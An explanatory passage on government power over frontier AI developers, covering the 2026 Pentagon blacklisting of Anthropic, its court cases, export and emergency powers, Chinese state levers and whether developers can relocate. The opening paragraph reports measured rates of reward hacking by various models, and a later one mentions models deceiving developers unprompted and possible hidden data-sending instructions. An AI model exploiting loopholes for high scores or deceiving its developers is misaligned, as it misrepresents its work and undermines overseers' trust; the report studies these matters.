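The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. This is closer to deception because the result misrepresents the model's work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were Nvidia's. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company's training methods seem to matter far more here than its country.

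Some American officials also worry that Chinese developers have hidden instructions in their models that could send users' data to China. Semafor reported that nobody has produced solid evidence of this. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is true, as it is of any model whose training outsiders can't inspect.

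Companies everywhere have done little about the possibility of a model deceiving its developers without being instructed to. In 2025 AI Lab Watch scored DeepMind 8% and Anthropic 3% on preventing this, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek 2% each.

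## What power a home government has over its AI developers

Companies in one country can differ widely in how careful they are, but they share a home government that can reward, restrict or punish them. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, so its government relies mostly on older laws about purchasing, trade, emergencies and defence. In 2026 it used its power openly against Anthropic, and the lawsuits that followed made an unusual amount of evidence public. Chinese officials have broader powers, and outsiders see much less of how they use them.

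### The American tools

| Tool | Legal basis | Trigger | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Ordinary contracting law | A decision to buy | Decline the contract, or protest an unfair award |
| Supply-chain risk designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | A written finding that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available | Sue in a district court under the first law, or petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days under the second |
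| Export control | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A Commerce Department decision that a transfer needs a licence | Apply for a licence or appeal to the department; court review is narrow |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | A presidential declaration of an emergency that comes largely from abroad | Sue in federal court |
| Compelled production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | A presidential finding that national defence needs the product | Sue in federal court |
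| Compelled access to data | Warrants, the CLOUD Act and foreign intelligence law | A criminal investigation or an intelligence need | Ask the responsible court to cancel or narrow the order |

The government needs no special power to choose its suppliers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A company that objects to the clause can turn down the work, but it has no right to a contract on its own terms.

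A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its systems. Congress passed § 3252 in 2010 because it feared attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the newer § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Section 4713 requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though the agency can delay both in an urgent case.

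US export controls can apply inside the country as well as at the border. If an engineer shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. The Commerce Department can also send a single company a letter requiring a licence for particular transfers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency, so a company that sued would usually have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

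The emergency powers law lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. It doesn't cover purely domestic business, but frontier developers have foreign investors, customers and suppliers. Courts have limited this power. They stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs.

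Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can make a company accept government orders and fill them first. President Biden based his 2023 reporting requirement for AI developers on another part of the Act. Courts have not settled whether the Act could force a company to supply something it doesn't normally sell, such as a model without its usual restrictions. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which gives legislators some control.

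Prosecutors with a warrant can demand a company's records of what a user typed, even if the company stores them abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American providers without an individual warrant. A provider can object before a special court that mostly works in secret. Yahoo did so under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008.

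### China's tools

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights and lets people report abuses to higher authorities, but it doesn't provide for an independent court to review a request in advance. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data to the police and security agencies for national security or criminal investigations. These laws don't show how often officials make such demands of AI companies, but a company that received one would have little legal ground for refusing.

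Licensing is a more routine power that a government can hold over developers. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This gives Chinese officials a say before the public gets access, a power no American agency has by law. They can use it to require safeguards against fraud or dangerous instructions, as well as to enforce censorship. The rules don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

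The Chinese Communist Party can also influence a company from inside. The Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate, and party rules call for one wherever at least three members work. In a private company, such an organisation usually has no formal vote on business decisions, and its influence varies. The state sometimes also takes a small shareholding with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats.

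Chinese officials can cite national security to stop citizens from leaving the country. In 2025 several news organisations, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. Travel limits give the government power over people even when their company is registered or keeps its servers elsewhere.

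### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The fullest account of what went wrong is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the government did not dispute most of the facts she relied on.

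The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were less strict than its terms for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can choose and attack a target without a human decision.

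In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email over the winter with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

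A military operation in January worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In a remark to a Pentagon software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Michael later cited the remark as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

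Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin pointed out, Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

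Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

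OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just replaced his company, so he may not have been impartial. Still, it is unclear how much such principles restrict the Pentagon if it can use the model for anything it considers lawful.

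Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, under both supply-chain laws. The main justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, one business day after the public announcement. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and said the two sides were "very close".

More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic about the designation. The company estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

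### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case rests on democratic accountability, because the president, who commands the armed forces, is elected and Amodei is not. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block Pentagon blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman had said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already limits how the military can use AI, and a company's terms of service only give that company a veto.

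The limits also raise a practical concern, because a commander can't plan an operation that depends on reaching a supplier for permission. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The problem could be worse if the restriction is in the model itself, because the military might discover it only when the model refuses. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

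Anthropic argues that a company should be able to say what its product can't do safely, and to refuse work that conflicts with the company's values. It did not claim a general right to approve military operations. Its argument about surveillance is not only technical, because lawful surveillance can still threaten people's freedom. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to obey the law offers little protection against uses of AI that legislators have not yet considered.

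The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic by harming its business with other customers. It also equates the president's wishes with the public's decision, although Congress is elected too and could write rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind every supplier.

The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic prohibited. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on television in November that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. RedState, whose account otherwise favoured the administration, reported that Anthropic had permitted weapons development.

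### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two supply-chain laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to choose other suppliers by lawful means. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation during what it called an active military conflict, the U.S. war with Iran. The judges agreed that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges", and they sped up the case.

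Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a chance to respond in advance. She also found that the company did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in § 3252, and that Hegseth had no authority to order what she called a "secondary boycott" by contractors. Anthropic lost one major claim, that the president's order had violated the separation of powers.

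The government's security argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and Michael did not explain in his memo why that testing would fail. The government also conceded that its distrust of Anthropic was its only reason to consider Claude riskier than other "black box" models.

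On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Rao. The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in § 4713. Anthropic argued that the word implied malice, since it followed terms such as "sabotage". The majority held that malice was not necessary. In its view, Anthropic's deliberate training of Claude to refuse some tasks was manipulation even if the company had "noble intentions", as RedState reported.

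The majority relied partly on two incidents that Lin had considered weak evidence. In the first, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The second was the remark about the January operation. Weak evidence was enough because the majority applied a lenient test. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was involved.

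Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She argued that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

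The two laws' different wording explains why the courts reached different conclusions about supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed over free speech. Lin thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic criticised the government, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was because the company refused a contract term. Lin's reading seems to fit Michael's memo better, since the memo says the risk increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But the memo also cites the contract terms, and Anthropic had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without punishment.

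The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to any leading American developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the ruling could encourage the government to act more aggressively against contractors it dislikes. A developer that wants military work now has a reason to remove restrictions, or at least to avoid defending them in public.

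### What remained in force in late 2026

After the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but the California injunction still protected Anthropic's other business from Trump's and Hegseth's orders. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* called this a "split litigation posture". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors had to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer told them to in writing.

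On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that this one would probably succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

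Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. The government also continued to work with the company on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. The designation therefore seriously damaged one part of Anthropic's business, but the company survived and kept working with the government.

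### The June directive and GPT-5.6

The second major use of government power in 2026 affected people in allied countries more directly. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, including for Americans. Companies that run online services rarely know their users' citizenship, so turning a model off for everyone may be the only quick and certain way to obey such an order.

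A restriction based on nationality resembles the export-control rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States. It is a blunt way to reduce risk, because it treats a British hospital researcher like an agent of a hostile state and doesn't stop an American criminal. But if a model can find unknown weaknesses in important software, a government may reasonably want time to repair its own systems before foreign intelligence services can use the model.

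The US government later lifted the order, but allied governments had already learned, days before the Evian summit, that it could cut off a product their companies and agencies might rely on. These governments had no formal part in the decision. A Canadian minister could complain to the White House but had no power under Canadian law to restore the service.

OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, also in mid-2026. A request has less legal force than an order, but it can be harder to challenge, because a company that agrees has nothing to take to court. The public may never see the government's reasons. The company may also fear the consequences of refusing, especially in a year when the same government has blacklisted one of its competitors. American practice comes closest to Chinese practice when the government uses this kind of informal pressure.

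The request may still have been sensible for AI safety reasons. A limited release gives testers time to find dangerous capabilities before millions of people have access. But no statute specifies what evidence justifies a delay, how long it can last or whether every developer gets the same treatment.

### What courts, the press and Congress changed

Courts made the largest difference in the Pentagon dispute. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, Lin's first injunction came 27 days after the president's order, and the administration complied with it. Anthropic could keep selling to other agencies and to contractors' civilian businesses while the case continued. A full ruling took six months, and a leading AI model can be out of date by then. The other court never suspended the designation.

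The government treated Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company, but publicity also brought it allies. Those who filed arguments on its side at the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. A fellow of the America First Policy Institute supported the government. The support for Anthropic did not decide the case, but it made it harder for officials to punish the company quietly.

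Congress influenced the outcome mainly through laws it had passed years earlier. Anthropic won under the 2010 statute, because legislators had written "adversary", but lost under the 2018 one, where they had written "any person". Hegseth notified congressional committees, as the law required, but did not describe in his letters what milder measures he had considered.

The courts protected Anthropic, but neither ruling stops the Pentagon from using another company's model for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic sought to limit. If several developers can supply similar models, one company's refusal may only change which company gets the contract.

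### Whether a Chinese company has similar recourse

A Chinese developer would struggle to get even an injunction like the first one Anthropic won. Chinese companies can sue government agencies under the Administrative Litigation Law, and some of them win, mostly in ordinary business disputes. But the law excludes acts of state in areas such as national defence and foreign affairs, and the courts are under the Communist Party's leadership. A company that fought a security order in public would also need newspapers willing to report its side and lawyers willing to take the risk.

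The closest well-known comparison comes from Chinese finance. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech criticising China's financial regulators. Ten days later the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $37 billion, a world record at the time. Regulators had genuine concerns about Ant's lending, so Ma's speech may not have been the only cause. Ant did not fight the decision in public. It restructured its business, Ma gave up control, and in 2023 the company accepted a fine of about $1 billion. By contrast, Anthropic sold its shares while it was still suing the US government and a senior official was still calling it a security risk.

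Chinese companies can still bargain privately, and officials who want a strong AI industry have reasons to listen. The first draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI would have required all of a model's output to be true and accurate. After businesses and legal scholars objected, regulators changed this to a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Private bargaining can soften a policy, but its success depends on what the government wants, and it gives a company little protection once the leadership has decided that the company itself is the problem.

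### Whom the American limits protect

Being headquartered in the United States affects both how much power the government has over a company and how well the company can resist it. The government can use the supply-chain laws just as easily against foreign suppliers, and Congress had mainly foreign threats in mind when it wrote § 3252. Lin suggested that the law lacks the usual notice procedures because most hostile adversaries are foreigners without due process rights. If Anthropic had been based in Toronto with no American operations, the Pentagon could still have excluded it, and the company would probably have had a weaker constitutional case. Compelled production and criminal threats depend much more on the company having people and property within the government's reach. These powers could also make it harder for an American company to move abroad.

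These protections mostly cover people and companies inside the country. Even the limit that Anthropic defended was on the mass surveillance of Americans, and its terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. An American developer's independence from its government therefore protects a German or a Brazilian less than it protects an American. Users abroad who lost access to Fable 5 could not vote against the officials responsible, and few could realistically have challenged the order in an American court.

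## Whether an AI developer can move to another country

A developer that objects to its home government could try to move abroad, and in 2026 an Austrian minister proposed that Anthropic set up in the European Union. No frontier developer has yet moved its headquarters to another country, and the American and Chinese governments both have ways to prevent it. If companies could move easily, a threat to leave might protect them almost as well as a lawsuit does.

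### Why American developers probably can't leave

The fullest case that American developers can't move abroad is Anders Woodruff's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. He imagines a company that wants to escape the US government's power completely, perhaps because officials are punishing it or it dislikes new regulations. The company would have to take four things with it.

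| What the company would have to move | How the government could stop it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse a licence to export them | Little, since moving controlled chips abroad already counts as an export |
| Money | Freeze accounts and block transfers under emergency powers | Whether the company's departure is a threat from abroad, as the law requires |
| Model weights and other intellectual property | Require an export licence, or use emergency powers | How far either law covers model weights |
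| Staff | No general power to keep them in the country | What they could achieve without the other three |

The president could use these powers without asking Congress, but would need its consent to nationalise a company. Woodruff therefore expects the government to stop developers from leaving some time before it takes any of them over, if it ever does either.

A frontier developer couldn't leave the United States in secret, because it would have to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of employees. Smugglers often move chips in batches of only a few thousand. The developer could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but the US government could press chipmakers, which depend on American equipment and software, not to supply it. Almost every large international bank also does business in the United States and would have to avoid the company. Woodruff thinks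 these losses would make a developer uncompetitive unless it was already far ahead.

He expects the US government to block a move to an allied country too. The United States has threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China, and has used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. An ally that gained a frontier developer would also depend less on Washington, giving Washington another reason to object.

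This is a prediction about politics, so it is less certain than the claim that the powers exist. Woodruff also says little about the courts, which protected much of Anthropic's business in the Pentagon dispute. No court has decided whether an American company's move to Toronto could be the kind of foreign threat that justifies emergency powers. But a company could win that case and still be ruined, since a months-long freeze on its chips and bank accounts might put it far behind its competitors.

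### Objections to Woodruff's argument

The US government has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and has supported large data centres in the Gulf, so critics doubt it would be strict about a company moving to Europe. Woodruff accepts this as weak evidence against his view. He replies that chip sales keep profits and jobs in the United States and make other countries more reliant on American suppliers. The government can also stop the sales later, but it would struggle to make a company come back. In June 2026, an administration that had been relaxed about chips cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, which supports his view.

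Another objection is that American export rules may not cover model weights. Woodruff wrote that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal, but the Trump administration had already dropped the general rule on weights. The June order showed that the government can restrict the export of weights without a general rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic also required a licence for "sending or taking" Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of the country.

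Most of the legal doubt is about whether letting people abroad use a model counts as exporting it. Someone who types a question to Fable 5 never receives the model, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has exported it to them. Copying the weights to a server in Paris looks much more like an ordinary export, and Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. The emergency powers law is a weaker basis for restrictions because it exempts "informational materials", and a customer that sued over the June order argued that the exemption applies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world as unprecedented. The government has since lifted the order, so the courts may never rule on it.

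A company could also move its managers and legal seat to Europe and keep renting American data centres. Woodruff argues that the US government would still have power over the company through its suppliers. The legal basis for this is less settled than his argument suggests, since the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. However, Treasury sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. The company would probably still depend on the US government's tolerance to operate, much as it did before the move.

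### How much computing power Europe could offer

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reached a similar conclusion in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* in March 2026, just after the Pentagon announced that it would blacklist Anthropic. He wanted American allies to benefit from the dispute but thought they had no chance of getting a whole company to move. His two reasons were computing power and capital. On capital, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in the United States, and a move would have meant starting again on a smaller stock exchange while OpenAI sold shares first.

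On computing power, Leicht compared about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic was gaining through a single project, with less than a seventeenth as many accelerators (chips suited to AI), roughly 57,000, in all of EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing programme. The European figure looks right, since the four largest EuroHPC machines, in Germany, Finland, Italy and Spain, have about 54,000 between them. Differences between the chips don't change the comparison much. By the manufacturers' figures, a Trainium2's peak speed is close to the average for the chips in those four machines. It is slower than the Nvidia chips in the German machine but faster than the chips in the Finnish and Italian ones.

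The comparison exaggerates Europe's weakness in one way. EuroHPC built its machines mainly for scientists, and the figure leaves out commercial data centres in Europe, many of which belong to American cloud companies. But new capacity matters more, and Leicht thought Europe could not build enough in time to keep Anthropic competitive. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt supercomputer in France, had only reached a preliminary agreement, and the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would not open before 2028.

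The gap has grown since March. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Anthropic signed agreements for 14.8 gigawatts of capacity in 11 months. Even at a generous 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, Europe's 57,000 accelerators would draw 114 megawatts, less than 1% of that total. Much of Anthropic's capacity doesn't exist yet and will arrive over several years. But one summer deal for AMD chips, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), could provide twice as much capacity as the whole French project.

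The financial commitments are just as large. Anthropic's share prospectus listed $542 billion to $567 billion in future spending on computing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the contracts at about $800 billion, so the total seems to depend on what is counted.

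At least some of this capacity is in the United States. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) describes a 350-megawatt site in Texas and a 460-megawatt site in West Virginia. Nscale, a British company, will rent out the West Virginia capacity, so even a European supplier will serve Anthropic from the United States.

### Hosting part of a developer

Leicht argued that allies should try to host "a sizeable minority" of American developers' computing, business and work with governments. In his view, a host country could threaten to switch off data centres that the developer needs, enforce a contract that guarantees access to the best models, and tax some of the profits. He suggested attracting developers with government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, quick permits for data centres and power plants, lower taxes, and exceptions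 to copyright and data protection rules.

Leicht developed the idea in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit with a podcast on AI and other global problems. A country would provide a large data centre, and in return the developer would promise to release the same models there as in the United States, at the same time. The main obstacle is speed, because a developer short of computing power won't wait four years to spread its political risk. Leicht put the benchmark for a large data centre at 18 to 24 months.

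Early attempts at hosting haven't gone well. OpenAI withdrew from its part of a British data centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. The wider technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble when American negotiators brought food standards into the talks. In Norway, Microsoft took over a project that OpenAI had partly abandoned.

The interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that a contract with a company would help if the US government ordered it to cut off foreigners. Leicht replied that American developers with data centres abroad would lobby for exceptions, and that the June order didn't break the principle of equal access, since Anthropic had shut down the two models for Americans too. That is true, but it means a promise of equal access would protect a host country when the United States wanted to keep an economic advantage for itself, but not when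 it restricted a model for security reasons. For models with restricted access, Leicht thought allies would also have to meet shared security standards, including limits on ties with China.

The kind of work a country hosts matters for AI safety too. A data centre that only runs finished models for customers would give Canada or Germany a bargaining tool, but little say in how the developer trains its next model in Texas. Leicht wanted hosts to allow training as well, which is why he proposed the exceptions on copyright and data. Countries competing for the same developer could also be tempted to weaken rules on dangerous capabilities, though he didn't suggest doing so.

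### The Austrian and British offers

In March, Leicht had warned politicians against making a public offer. In his view, the Trump administration knew that Anthropic couldn't leave, so an offer would give the company no leverage and would force it to prove its loyalty by refusing publicly.

In late June, after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission and asked the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital. The Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions* reported that he didn't say how this could happen and expected people to be sceptical. According to Mediafax's *Austria vrea să aducă în Europa una dintre cele mai puternice companii*,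 he thought Anthropic's presence would help Europe attract talent, keep capital and set standards without replacing its own AI companies.

The letter could have meant anything from a new headquarters to a European shareholding. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* read it as a proposal to move the headquarters. It called a move unrealistic, arguing that Anthropic is a patriotic company and that Trump would retaliate. It thought Europe had more leverage through the revenue American developers earn there, which they need to help pay for training runs and data centres. Anthropic didn't immediately comment, and five months later it sold its shares in New York.

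Britain also courted Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, with more apparent success. The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* reported in April that Anthropic planned office space for 800 staff in London, which the company called one of its "most important research and commercial hubs outside the US". Anthropic might have expanded there anyway, since London has many AI researchers. The expansion gives the British government some direct power over part of the company's work, but the headquarters remains in the United States, and the American government keeps most of its power over the company.

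### Manus and the limits of moving to Singapore

The best-known attempt to leave China was by a smaller company, Manus, which makes an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. It builds the agent on other companies' models, so it isn't a frontier developer. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it made Manus a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In December, Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion.

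Chinese authorities soon began to review the sale. They pointed to the company's continued reliance on Chinese talent and technology, Fortune (2026) reported. From March, they barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On April 27, China's main economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the agency gave no reasons. The foreign ministry said only that China reviews foreign investment according to its laws.

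The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. The law firm O'Melveny thinks this wording signalled that officials would look at where the technology came from rather than at corporate structure. In its reading, a company that moves its headquarters is still open to Chinese scrutiny if its founders, core technology or research still have ties to the mainland.

Meta had already completed the purchase but complied, perhaps partly because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Manus resumed independent operations on September 1 and then began to build a team for the Chinese market, according to *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party. In October it raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and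 Tencent. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* cited press reports that valued Manus at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. It also said both founders had appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September.

Manus therefore kept its base in Singapore, and its founders seem to be able to travel again. China stopped the sale to an American company rather than the move to Singapore, so Manus is an imperfect test of whether a Chinese frontier developer could move, although officials would presumably care more about losing DeepSeek than about losing a company that builds on other developers' models.

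The United States also blocks foreign purchases of its technology companies. In 2018, Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm. The treatment of the founders is a clearer difference between the two countries. An American official who objected to a merger would have no ordinary legal way to keep the chief executive in the country during the review.

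### Where companies still have a choice

Researchers who leave the United States can start a company elsewhere. Mistral's founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and the US government didn't stop them from setting up in Paris or buying American chips. Woodruff accepts that American staff could do the same, but doubts they could catch up without their old employer's technology, money and chips. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a competitive frontier project run by several allied countries would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is less than Anthropic alone has committed to future computing. He said a large group of rich democracies could afford it, but doubted that any finance ministry would agree to pay its share.

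Chinese founders may have to choose which country to base their company in before they hire anyone. The consultant Duncan Clark concluded from the Manus case that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

An existing company can choose where to put its next office or data centre. Woodruff expects even a gradual departure from the United States to cause a substantial backlash, and notes that the Biden administration briefly required companies to keep at least half their computing power there. Leicht is more optimistic because allies could present the same investment to Washington as a way of buying American technology. Anthropic's London expansion fits his view, as there is no sign that the US government punished the company for it. But an office for 800 people is a much smaller loss to the United States than a data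 centre for training frontier models would be.

Companies also choose their investors, within limits. China now requires technology companies to get government approval before accepting American capital, according to daily.dev. American developers have more freedom, and the pension and sovereign wealth funds that Leicht mentioned could buy large stakes in them. This might give an allied country some influence over where a developer expands, but the developer would still be subject to American law.

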